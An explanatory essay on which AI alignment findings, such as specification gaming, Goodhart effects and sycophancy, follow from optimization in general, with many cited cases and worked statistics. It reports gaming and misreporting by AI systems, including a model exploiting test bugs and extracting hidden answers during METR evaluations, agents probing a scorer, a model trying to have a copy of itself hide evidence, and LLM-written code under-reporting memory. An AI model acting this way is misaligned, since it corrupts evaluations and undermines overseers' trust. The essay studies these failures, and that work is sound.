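# Which AI alignment findings follow from optimization in general, and which depend on deep learning

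## What it means for a finding to follow from optimization in general

AI alignment is the study of whether AI systems do what their designers intend, and how to make them do so. Researchers have documented several ways systems fail. Some score well on a test without doing the task it was meant to measure. Some learn a goal that matches the intended one during training but diverges from it later. Chatbots flatter their users. Most of the recent evidence comes from large neural networks trained on human text, so some of these findings might not recur in an AI built another way. Whether a finding would recur depends on how much its explanation relies on how the AI is built.

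Two cases lie near the ends of that range. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes the first, in which researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried out GenProg, a tool that repairs software by breeding variants and favouring those that pass more tests. They used it on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order.

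The other case is from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which studies how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where to break lines in text of fixed width. The model receives text only as a string of integers, so it has to count the characters in each line. Its internal activity represents the running count as a position on a twisting curve that fits almost entirely into six dimensions. Components called attention heads rotate this curve against a similar curve for the line width, so that the two line up when the end of the line is a certain distance away. Overwriting the count inside the model changed its line breaks accordingly.

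A procedure that favours higher-scoring versions and a test that a worthless version can pass are enough to explain the empty list. The explanation would hold even if the procedure were not evolutionary or did not run on a computer. Explaining the rotating curves requires attention heads, and a machine without them cannot show that pattern.

### The basic terms

A *search process* is any procedure that generates candidates and keeps or strengthens those that score better. Examples include GenProg, a chess program comparing lines of play, and a person who draws twenty answers from a chatbot and keeps the best.

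The *true goal*, G, is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. The *proxy*, M, is the measure the search process optimizes instead. For the sorting program, G is a program that sorts and M is the number of tests passed. The *discrepancy* is the difference M − G. It is small for most honest attempts at a repair and very large for the empty list.

Proxies seldom match goals exactly. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* attributes this to limits of time, information and resources. For example, journal editors can't yet know whether a study will replicate when they decide whether to accept it, and a standardized test can include only a limited number of questions.

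*Selection pressure* is how strongly a search process favours high scorers. In "best of n", someone draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest M, so raising n increases the pressure. At n = 1 there is no pressure, and at n = 1,000 the candidate kept comes from the far upper end of the scores.

*Evolutionary search* copies candidates with random changes and lets those that score better leave more copies. The scoring rule is called the *fitness function*. Lehman and colleagues stress that evolution requires replication, variation and selection, but no particular medium.

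In *reinforcement learning*, a system produces actions or outputs, receives a numerical reward for them, and changes so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The reward is a proxy unless the designers have written down exactly what they want.

*Gradient descent* is the usual way to train a *neural network*, which consists of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called its *weight*. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly, each in the direction that reduces the error on the training examples. It is a search process in the sense above, although it keeps one candidate at a time and evolution keeps a population.

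The remaining terms belong to current AI, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines most of them similarly. A *language model* learns from large amounts of text to perform tasks such as writing or summarizing. In the first and most expensive stage of training, it learns to predict text. A model that has completed only this stage is a *base model*. In *preference tuning*, which comes afterwards, people judge which answers are better, and further training shifts the model towards the answers they favour. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known form. The *transformer* is the neural network design behind most current language models. Its distinctive part is *attention*, which weighs, for each piece of text, which other pieces matter to it. An *attention head* is one of the many units that do this.

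### The search process and its product

GenProg did all the selecting on test scores, and that selection produced the empty-list program. The program itself only returns an empty list. It has no aims and compares no options, so calling it a cheat is misleading.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) reserves the word *optimizer* for a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap has a purpose because a designer searched through possible shapes for one that keeps water in, but it isn't an optimizer because it does no searching itself. Good results are therefore not enough to establish that something is an optimizer, since that depends on how it works internally.

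A search process can produce a system that itself searches. Hubinger and colleagues give humans as an example. To a first approximation, natural selection favours whatever spreads genes, and it produced brains that plan. Yet people do not in general plan to spread their genes, and some decide to have no children. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy is loose, and they offer it to illustrate the concepts and only to some extent as proof that such a thing can happen. A system's training objective may differ from what the designer wanted, and separately, the goal inside the trained system, if it has one, may differ from the training objective.

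Whether a finding is about a search process or its product affects whether it carries over from one kind of AI to another. Evidence that training on reward favours high-scoring behaviour, which is a claim about the search process, does not establish that the trained model wants reward. That further claim requires evidence that the model has wants, or something like them, and that reward is their object. Words like "gaming" and "hacking" need the same care because they can suggest intent. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) collect cases from government, ecology, neuroscience and AI in which a measure drifts away from its goal, and they conclude that this can happen without anyone intending it.

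### Arguing from premises

To argue that a finding follows from optimization in general, one lists the premises that explain it and checks that the explanation uses nothing else. The finding should then appear wherever those premises hold. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) reason this way about behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They attribute this behaviour to a misspecified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. If they are right, neither a better algorithm nor a different one of equal strength would fix the problem.

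The premises that matter for alignment findings fall into six levels, ordered roughly by how much they assume about a system, from least to most.

| Level | Premise | What it helps to explain | Where the premise fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A process selects on a proxy | Specification gaming, Goodhart effects | A search scored on exactly what its designer wants |
| 2 | A system learns from finite data | Goal misgeneralization | A planner with hand-written rules and goal |
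| 3 | A decision-maker is retargetable | Instrumental incentives | A program that returns an empty list whatever its settings |
| 4 | Training rewards people's approval | Sycophancy | A base model |
| 5 | Training data consist of human text | Behaviour copied from that text | A game-playing program that learns only by playing itself |
| 6 | The system is a neural network, or more narrowly a transformer | Patterns in the network's internals | GenProg's evolved programs |

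*Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a measure to lose its value as a guide once people or machines optimize it. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a system competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Hubinger and colleagues give the toy example of a maze-solver trained only on mazes with red doors. "Go to the door" and "go to the red thing" fit the data equally well, and nothing in training determines which goal it learns.

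Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, give a standard decomposition that shows where finite data enter. Let L be a model's average error over all the situations it will meet. Call the model that training actually delivers f₁, the model of the same design that fits the training data best f₂, the model of that design that would do best over all situations f₃, and the best conceivable model of any design f₄. Then

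L(f₁) − L(f₄) = [L(f₁) − L(f₂)] + [L(f₂) − L(f₃)] + [L(f₃) − L(f₄)].

The brackets are, in order, the errors from imperfect search, from finite data, and from a design that cannot express the ideal solution. The search error can be negative, although Maier and colleagues take all three to be zero or more. Training that stops early can produce a model that does better in the world at large than the one that best fits the training data. Maier and colleagues' conclusion still holds that in practice training almost never produces the model its objective describes, even when the objective is flawless.

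Maier and colleagues connect learning from finite data to selecting on a proxy, since the score on the training set stands in for the score on everything. The two are still worth keeping apart because they have different remedies. More varied mazes would separate doors from red things, but a thousand more sorting tests with the same scoring rule wouldn't help, because the empty list would pass them all.

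A decision-maker is *retargetable* if permuting its parameters can move its choice from one set of outcomes to another, as a route planner can be set to any town on the map. An *instrumental incentive* is a reason to seek something, such as resources or continued operation, because it serves many different final goals. The link between them is roughly that if most towns lie beyond the same bridge, most settings of the planner will produce a route across it. This applies whether the planner was trained or programmed by hand.

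Each level in the table does not necessarily include those above it. A base model learns from human text without any training on approval, and a robot could learn from people's approval without any training on text. Many findings also depend on more than one level. *Sycophancy*, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, depends on selection on a proxy and on that proxy being human approval. If another flawed measure replaced approval, there would still be reason to expect the search to exploit some flaw in it, but no reason to expect flattery.

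Even the counting curve finding has parts that differ in how general they are. Gurnee and colleagues compare the model's overlapping detectors, each active for a range of character counts, with place cells, the neurons in a mouse's brain that fire when it is at particular locations. If brains and transformers both represent a continuous quantity with overlapping detectors, that part of the finding probably does not depend on the transformer, though the rotation by attention heads does. How general a finding is therefore depends on how much detail its description includes.

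Any argument of this form has two limits. First, the explanation may be wrong, or may depend on a premise that nobody noticed because every system tested so far satisfied it. Second, the same behaviour can arise from another cause even when the listed premises are absent. For example, a base model has not been trained on approval, but it might still agree with its users because people in its training text often agree with each other.

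### Conditions, frequency and severity

Even general results have conditions, so the use of a proxy is not enough to show that optimization will end badly. John and colleagues claim that feedback based on an imperfect proxy creates pressure for the proxy and the goal to diverge, and that they do diverge when nothing in the system counterbalances or constrains that pressure. Often the failure is only partial. The mathematical work that Maier and colleagues draw on is also conditional. In the families of probability distributions it covers, strong selection on M can go on raising G, stop helping, or do harm, depending on how common extreme discrepancies are compared with extreme values of G.

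Saying that a finding will recur means that we should expect to see it in systems that satisfy the premises. How frequent and how severe it will be are separate questions. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, so an argument for recurrence alone is not enough to estimate risk.

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for anecdotes about evolved programs, received 90 submissions and published 32. These are good evidence that flawed fitness functions get exploited repeatedly across unrelated projects. They don't show how often this happens, because people don't submit anecdotes about runs in which nothing odd happened. Lehman and colleagues also report that GenProg often repairs programs as intended. The frequency of exploitation also depends on the strength of the search. Krakovna and colleagues note that a very good algorithm may find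 an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss, so a slightly flawed objective can be harmless for years and then become harmful when a stronger algorithm is used.

How much harm a flawed proxy causes depends on what the search can affect. The researchers who got an empty list changed the test and carried on. In Hanoi in 1902, as John and colleagues recount, French colonial officials offered a bounty for rat tails. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but rats without tails appeared in the streets, and some people began breeding rats. When the scheme ended, the breeders released their rats, and the city had more rats than before. Selection on a flawed proxy explains both episodes, but we can't use it to predict which would do more harm.

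The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes both kinds of claim about *reward hacking*, the usual name for specification gaming when the objective is a reward. It treats reward hacking as a problem both for models trained on human feedback and for those trained against automatic checkers of mathematics and code, as we would expect if a flawed reward is enough to cause it. The survey calls reward hacking a "theoretical curiosity" in older reinforcement learning, which understates the problem, since Krakovna and colleagues had gathered roughly 60 examples by 2020. It also holds that large models bring "qualitatively new and systemic risks". That may well be true, but it doesn't follow from the use of a proxy alone. It would depend on what large models can do and how much people let them do.

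## Specification gaming in evolution, reinforcement learning and language models

If selection on a flawed measure is enough to cause specification gaming, then gaming should appear in search processes that have little else in common. Researchers have recorded it in evolutionary search, in reinforcement learning, in language models, and in hybrids where a language model writes the candidates and an evolutionary loop selects among them. A search can find a flaw in the measure by chance, a mistake can happen to score well, or a system can work out how it is scored.

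### Evolutionary search

In 1994 Karl Sims bred simulated creatures built from connected blocks, hoping that some would walk. Lehman and colleagues recount that he scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures that evolved were tall and rigid, and they fell over instead of walking, some adding a somersault to keep their speed up. Falling converted the potential energy of a tall body into speed. To prevent this, Sims had to let each creature settle before scoring began.

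Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump and ran into the same problem twice. He first scored the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached, and some creatures scored well by being tall and standing still. He then scored the height reached by the block that started lowest, and some scores rose nearly tenfold. When Krcah watched those creatures, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung its lowest block high into the air without a jump.

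GenProg, the program-repair tool that produced the empty list, supplied other cases. In one experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct output stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, but the researchers read the code and found that the programs were still broken. One had deleted the text files, and the test gave full marks to it and all its peers because there was nothing left to compare against. In another project, the fitness function limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, since sleeping uses no processor time.

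A flaw can also be in the data that a test presents. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their inputs. Food and poison had always alternated, so a network could score perfectly by eating every other object. Putting the objects in random order solved the problem.

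Charles Ofria studied small self-copying programs under high mutation rates and wanted to prevent mutations from making them copy themselves faster. His system paused at every mutation, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted any mutant that outpaced its parent. Copying rates stayed flat for a while, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so his system failed to delete mutants that copied faster outside the test.

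Ofria then used the same random inputs in the test as in the ordinary environment. That helped, but programs evolved that performed the tasks that made them faster only some of the time. A program that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could still gain from the task afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

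Researchers usually noticed such flaws because a score looked too good or because someone examined the winning candidates. Robert Feldt grew suspicious when software for braking aircraft on a carrier deck became nearly perfect almost at once. It was applying forces so large that the number overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded zero force, which counted as a very gentle stop. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. His algorithm put all the atoms at the same point in space, which is impossible but which their energy model allowed. The physicists patched the model, but the next search produced a result that broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

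The carbon search used the physicists' own well-tested model, so careless scoring is not the whole explanation. Experts leave out conditions they would never think of violating. Unless those conditions affect the score, nothing keeps a search that lacks the experts' background knowledge from violating them.

### Reinforcement learning

Krakovna and colleagues describe a reinforcement learning agent that controlled a robot arm. Its designers wanted it to stack a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Turning the block over also raises that face and is easier than picking the block up and placing it, so the agent learned to do that instead. A fuller description of a stack would require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Both conditions are easy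 to forget because people take them for granted.

Another agent steered a boat in the racing game Coast Runners. Its designers wanted it to finish the race as quickly as possible, and they also rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the course. This is *reward shaping*, which means giving rewards on the way to a goal so that the agent can start learning before it reaches the goal. The boat learned to circle, hitting the same blocks over and over.

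Krakovna and colleagues point out that shaping rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are *potential-based*. A potential-based reward pays only for changes in some measure of progress, Φ. If we ignore any discounting of later rewards, moving from state s to state s′ earns Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Over a whole run the intermediate terms cancel, which leaves

total shaping reward = Φ(final state) − Φ(starting state).

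The green blocks gave a reward on every hit, so the boat could earn more by circling than by finishing. A potential-based reward would have prevented this, because a boat gains nothing from it by circling back to where it began. It wouldn't have helped the Lego designers, whose mistake was in how they described the final outcome.

Both failures are obvious in a video of the agent but would not have been apparent from the reward totals alone. Video can also mislead people. In a grasping task that relied on human feedback, an agent learned to hover its hand between the camera and the object, which fooled the person judging it into thinking it had grasped the object.

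Specification gaming also happens without computers. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a student who is rewarded for good homework and copies someone else's answers. The people in Hanoi who bred rats to collect a bounty are a real example. The student and the breeders could predict that the loophole would be rewarded before they tried it. An evolving population can't do this, but a language model might be able to.

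### Language models under test

METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI models, faced this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR gives a model software tasks of varying difficulty and estimates its *50% time horizon*. This is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

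METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows, rather than solving the problem within the expected constraints. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol included exploits in its intermediate submissions, and these exploits revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

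METR's standard method counts cheating attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raises the estimate above 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Excluding them gives 71 hours, but with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

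Each way of scoring an attempt in which the model cheated assumes something about what it could have done without cheating. Counting the attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved the problem honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. The width of the resulting range of estimates doesn't measure how often the model cheated, because a few long tasks can change the estimate a lot.

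GenProg selected programs using the same tests they exploited, whereas METR evaluated a finished model without training it further on its scores. Selection during the evaluation therefore can't explain why the model exploited tests. Earlier training on automatically scored programming tasks is a plausible cause, but METR's results can't establish that. METR also believes that the prompts and exact wording of the task can affect how often a model cheats, so some of the behaviour may depend on how the model interprets its instructions.

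A far more serious case occurred in July 2026, when AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's August report concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers (METR, 2026). This is an interpretation of their conduct, and it leaves open what it means for such systems to have motives. If it is correct, the agents were investigating the measure itself, which is very different from a creature falling over because falling happens to score well.

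### Language models inside an evolutionary loop

A language model can also replace random mutation in evolutionary search. It writes candidate programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the better ones go into the next prompt as examples. Exploits in these systems could come from the selection, the model, or both.

Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2027), in *VULCAN*, used Claude Opus 4.5 in this way to write rules that decide what to remove when a cache (a small, fast store of data) fills up. They ran fifty rounds, each producing one rule, and scored the rules in a simulator on ten records of real storage traffic. The rules appeared to beat a simple baseline, which removes whatever arrived first, by 3% to 5.1%.

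Part of that gain was false. Each rule had to report how much memory it used for its own notes about each stored item, and the simulator used that figure to decide whether the cache had room for more. Rules that reported 16 bytes per item used up to 40, so the simulator let them store more than the cache could hold, which raised their hit rates. Dwivedula and colleagues discovered this by reading the code.

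The paper calls the under-reporting both a bug and reward hacking, and which description fits better depends partly on how many of the fifty rules had the fault. According to the appendix, all fifty did, but according to the main text, several did, including the best performer. If all fifty had it, selection had little variation in under-reporting to act on, and the fault must have come largely from the model that wrote the rules. If only some had it, their inflated scores would have made them more likely to serve as examples for later rounds, much as evolution spreads a beneficial mutation.

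In a second experiment, the researchers gave the same model a coding agent's tools, so that it could explore the simulator's code and run tests before submitting a rule. None of the ten resulting rules exploited the memory loophole. We would expect this result if the under-reporting began as a mistake that a better-informed programmer could avoid, but ten is a small sample and the set-ups differed in several ways. Four of the ten rules did alter internal counters that rules may read but must not change, which broke the simulator's conventions but did not necessarily raise their scores.

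In Vulcan, the framework that Dwivedula and colleagues built in response, developers write the code that tracks memory use. The language model supplies only the decision function, so it cannot misreport memory use. But restricting a search can also limit how much improvement it finds. In another trial, the model could choose only among eight items that a standard rule had already shortlisted. Its best version reduced cache misses by 0.05% to 7.76% relative to the baseline, hardly better than the 0.04% to 7.53% that the standard rule achieved alone.

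Mathematicians have met similar problems with AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs with a language model. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied it to 67 problems and observed a "cheating phenomenon". One cause was an evaluator that checked a condition only at selected points. For example, if a problem calls for a function that is positive everywhere but the evaluator tests it at only a thousand points, a function that dips below zero between two of them will pass. The system also exploited unreliable answers in set-ups that relied on cheaper language models.

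Georgiev and colleagues designed some evaluators to rule out false solutions in advance. For one problem, they needed to count how often points lie exactly on lines, which a computer can't determine using rounded decimals. They restricted the points to whole-number coordinates, which allow exact checking but exclude some valid arrangements.

In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, Bérczi (2026) used AlphaEvolve on a geometry problem about a procedure that repeatedly simplifies a shape with badly behaved points. Proving that the procedure always finishes requires a function of the shape whose value keeps decreasing. In the first few runs, AlphaEvolve found functions that exploited signals of elapsed time, such as a count of certain features the procedure had created so far. A function can decrease steadily by following that count without capturing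 anything useful about the shape. Bérczi restricted the information available to the functions and required identical inputs to give identical outputs. He also logged each function's behavior at each step, which helped him detect perfect scores that came only from a weak set of tests.

### How common specification gaming is

Most of these cases come from collections of striking examples, which leave out the uneventful runs. They therefore can't show how often specification gaming occurs, the same objection raised earlier to Lehman and colleagues' anecdotes. It also applies to the Krakovna list, which combines earlier lists with new contributions. Lehman and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between the intended and actual target of selection is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises researchers. Even if they are right, we still don't know what share of all experiments have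 this mismatch.

Selective reporting can also hide failures. Lehman and colleagues say that researchers tend to fix the bug, rerun the experiment and leave the episode out of the published paper. The collections also omit exploits that nobody noticed. They may therefore overstate or understate how often specification gaming happens, and we can't determine which from the collections alone.

A few studies do report totals from which a rate can be calculated. Dwivedula and colleagues report the memory fault in fifty out of fifty rules on one count, and in none of ten after they gave the same model better tools. These are the clearest figures available here, but they differ too much for either to be treated as a general rate. Bérczi ran roughly eleven experiments and saw the time-based exploit in the first few. Georgiev and colleagues set out to report every problem they tried, including failures,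 but they do not say how many involved cheating. METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same software for running agents, although its post gives no percentage.

Counting cases of specification gaming also requires a rule for what qualifies. Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped Lego block with a move by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, that surprised human experts and proved pivotal in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. Both were unexpected ways to achieve the stated objective, and they differ only in that the designers wanted AlphaGo to win at Go. Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on a spectrum and say there is no objective way to separate the good from the bad, so two careful researchers could report different rates from the same runs.

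The objection therefore rules out using the anecdotes to estimate how common specification gaming is. It is much weaker against the claim that specification gaming doesn't depend on one kind of AI, because a single well-documented case without a given feature is enough to show that the feature isn't necessary. GenProg's broken repairs did not involve a neural network, the Lego arm did not learn from human text, and neither case used human approval as the reward. The collections can't show that every search with a flawed measure will exploit it. That depends on how strongly the search selects and how large the flaw is, and studying those effects requires mathematics and controlled comparisons.

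### Stumbling on a flaw and recognizing it

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that exploitation becomes strategic once a model can reason about how people evaluate it. There is some evidence for this. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident apparently set out to study their scorer. Evolution lacks this foresight, so a flaw can influence it only after some candidate has happened to exploit the flaw and scored better.

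Behaviour alone is often not enough to show whether a system recognizes a flaw or selection has simply favoured exploiting it. Ofria's programs behaved well under test and differently elsewhere, which would look like deceit in a person. But they were tiny pieces of code, and deleting every mutant that copied quickly in the test was enough to produce the result. To show that a language model recognizes a flaw, researchers need further evidence, such as reasoning that refers to the scorer, or exploits that appear on a new test before any selection on that test. METR's evaluation offers some evidence of both. The memory fault in the cache rules offers little of either, even though a language model wrote the rules.

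The difference affects how well repairs work. Lehman and colleagues report that changing GenProg's fitness function or banning certain behaviours eventually led to working programs. That approach relies on people seeing each exploit, and a model that understands the test might conceal what it does. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was open enough for OpenAI to catch, but adds that a future model with a cleaner record could be more worrying, because training might have taught it to avoid detection.

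| | Evolution | Reinforcement learning | Language model in an evolutionary loop | Language model under test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared condition | The fitness function rewards some unwanted candidates | The reward favours some unwanted behaviour | The evaluator accepts some false solutions | The test gives credit for some disallowed methods |
| Source of new attempts | Random changes | The agent's trial actions | Code that the model writes | The model's own reasoning and actions |
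| Role of the score | Decides which candidates leave more copies | Strengthens behaviour that earned reward | Decides which programs serve as examples | Records the result; any selection came earlier, in training |
| How the flaw turns up | By chance | By trial and error | By chance, by a coding mistake, or perhaps by recognition | Probably by recognition in at least some cases |
| How people notice | Suspiciously good scores; a look at the candidates | Watching the agent | Reading the code; logging its behaviour | Checking attempts for cheating |
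| Main difficulty in fixing it | The next search may find another flaw | Designers forget conditions that seem obvious | Tighter limits can exclude good solutions | The model may hide what it does |

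## When selecting on an imperfect measure stops helping

Some imperfect measures stay useful under very strong selection, while others stop helping at weaker selection. We can make this difference precise with a short model in which the measure is M = G + ξ, where ξ is the discrepancy between M and G. We draw candidates at random from a pool and keep either all those whose M exceeds a threshold or the one with the highest M out of n. A higher threshold or a larger n means stronger selection.

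The model applies however the candidates were produced. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) say the candidates can be research papers, strategic plans or the weights of a neural network, including networks already trained for 100,000 steps of gradient descent. The kind of AI affects the result only through how G and ξ vary among the candidates and whether they vary together.

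### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimization can break the link between a measure and a goal. In the *regressional* variant, selecting for a high measure M also selects for high noise ξ, because both the goal and the noise contribute to M. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Height is imperfectly correlated with ability, so the tallest candidate is seldom the best player.

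The *extremal* variant occurs when a relationship that holds for ordinary candidates fails for extreme ones. A straight line can fit a short stretch of a curve well and be badly wrong further along. A wind gauge may also read too low in winds above its design limit, which changes the relationship between measured wind and damage.

In the *causal* variant, the person using the measure acts in a way that changes the relationship between the measure and the goal. Someone who builds many windmills where a model predicts strong wind will slow the wind. The *adversarial* variant requires another party with its own goals, such as the rat breeders of Hanoi.

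Filtering a fixed pool can produce only the regressional and extremal variants. In the causal and adversarial variants, someone's actions change the candidates or how M relates to G, so statistics gathered beforehand no longer apply. Most of the theorems below concern fixed pools, so they don't cover people gaming the measure.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call a version of the regressional effect the *optimizer's curse*. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers someone who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. Suppose three options are each worth zero, and each estimate contains a random error with mean zero and standard deviation one. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the chooser should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With thirty such options, the expected disappointment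 is about 2.0.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that treats each estimate as evidence and shrinks it towards the chooser's prior expectation, with noisier estimates shrinking more. If the options' true values have mean 0 and variance 1, an estimate of 3 whose error has variance 1 shrinks to 1.5, while an estimate of 4 whose error has variance 9 shrinks to 0.4, so the ranking reverses. If every estimate is equally noisy, the ranking stays the same, so the chooser picks the same option but no longer expects too much of it on average. *Embedded Agency* considers the regressional variant the easiest to beat because Bayesian reasoning is available, but the correction works only for someone who knows how the errors are distributed.

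### Normal distributions

The arithmetic is simplest when G and ξ are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and so does any weighted sum of the two. Give both a mean of zero. Let a be the variance of G, b the variance of ξ, and c their covariance, which is positive if the two tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The best prediction of G from M is then a straight line. Its slope is the covariance of G with M, which is a + c, divided by the variance of M, which is a + b + 2c:

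expected G given M = M × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the slope is one half. On average, the best of 1,000 candidates has an M of about 4.6 and a G of about 2.3. The score overstates the winner's quality by a factor of two, but the winner is still far better than a random candidate, whose G averages zero. Stronger selection still helps. The best of 10,000 has an average G of about 2.7.

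*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proves that the correlation between M and G among the survivors nevertheless falls to zero as the bar rises. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities move together. In the example it is 0.71 across the whole pool and about 0.25 among the top one in 1,000. The survivors' scores lie close together just above the bar, while their G varies about as much as it would if they all had the same score, so M is a poor guide to which survivor has the highest G. Their average G still rises with the bar, so a weak correlation among top scorers doesn't show that selection has stopped working.

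Selection can lower G if the covariance is negative enough. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the slope is −0.25. The best of 1,000 still has an M of about 4.6, but its G averages about −1.1, even though neither distribution yields many extreme values. The slope is negative when c is below −a, which is possible only if the discrepancy varies more than the goal does (b greater than a). Majka and El-Mhamdi state their result on rising G for a greater than b, which excludes the harmful case.

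A measure like this is harmful from the start. Its correlation with G over the whole pool is −0.35, which a modest sample would reveal. Under joint normality, predicted G is a straight-line function of the measure, so selecting on the measure can't help at first and harm later.

Negative covariance can also help the designer. If c stays at −1.5 but a = 4 and b = 1, the slope is 1.25, so winners are on average better than their scores. Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional effect unavoidable, which is true for the independent noise in their model but not for every discrepancy.

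### A rare loophole

Suppose G is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and M equals G, except that one candidate in 1,000, chosen independently of G, gets 100 extra points by mistake. The table compares this case with a perfect measure and with the noisy measure above (a = b = 1, c = 0).

| Mean G of the best of n | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect measure | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
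| Normal noise in every score | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Perfect except for the loophole | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Among 100 candidates, the chance that at least one has the bonus is about 10%. Among 1,000 it is 63%, and a candidate with the bonus wins whatever its G. Among 10,000, about ten have the bonus, and the winner is the best of those ten, so its G is no higher than if we had chosen from only ten candidates with a perfect measure. The winner's G then rises again, to about 2.5 at n = 100,000, because the top-scoring candidates all have the same bonus and differ only in G.

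The loophole measure is more accurate than the noisy one for 999 candidates in 1,000, and it is the better choice up to n = 100. A test on 100 random candidates would find perfect agreement with G nine times in ten.

Selection in this example wastes effort, but on average it does no worse than a random draw. The same is true whenever ξ is independent of G. A candidate with a higher G needs a smaller ξ to reach the cutoff, so a higher G can't reduce its chance of being selected, and the average G of the selected candidates can't fall below the pool's. Selection can do worse than random only if ξ depends on G. This happened with GenProg's empty list, because the program that exploited the tests was also useless. If the candidates with the bonus had an average G of −5, the top scorer out of 10,000 would have an average G of about −3.5.

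### Heavy tails

The result in the loophole case depends on how common very large discrepancies are, which statisticians describe by the *tail* of a distribution. A normal distribution has a light tail, meaning that values far from the mean are extremely rare. A *power law* has a heavy tail. Doubling a large value reduces the chance of exceeding it only by a fixed factor, so enormous values occasionally occur. An exponential distribution lies near the boundary between light and heavy.

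El-Mhamdi and Hoang assume for most of their theorems that ξ is independent of G, and they study how the correlation between M and G changes as the top fraction α that is kept shrinks. They call Goodhart's law *weak* if the correlation falls to about zero, so that further selection is useless, and *strong* if it becomes negative, so that further selection does harm.

Suppose the goal G is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy is exponentially distributed. When an exponential variable exceeds a level, the expected excess is the same however high the level is. So once the selection threshold is above 1, raising it further doesn't change the distribution of G among the options that pass. Their average G stays constant, at a value close to 1 if the average discrepancy is small and close to 0.5, the pool's average, if it is very large.

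With a power law, the expected excess grows with the level. If the density of ξ falls off as x to the power −β, then for a high enough bar m, a survivor whose goal value is g has an expected score of

m + (m − g) / (β − 2).

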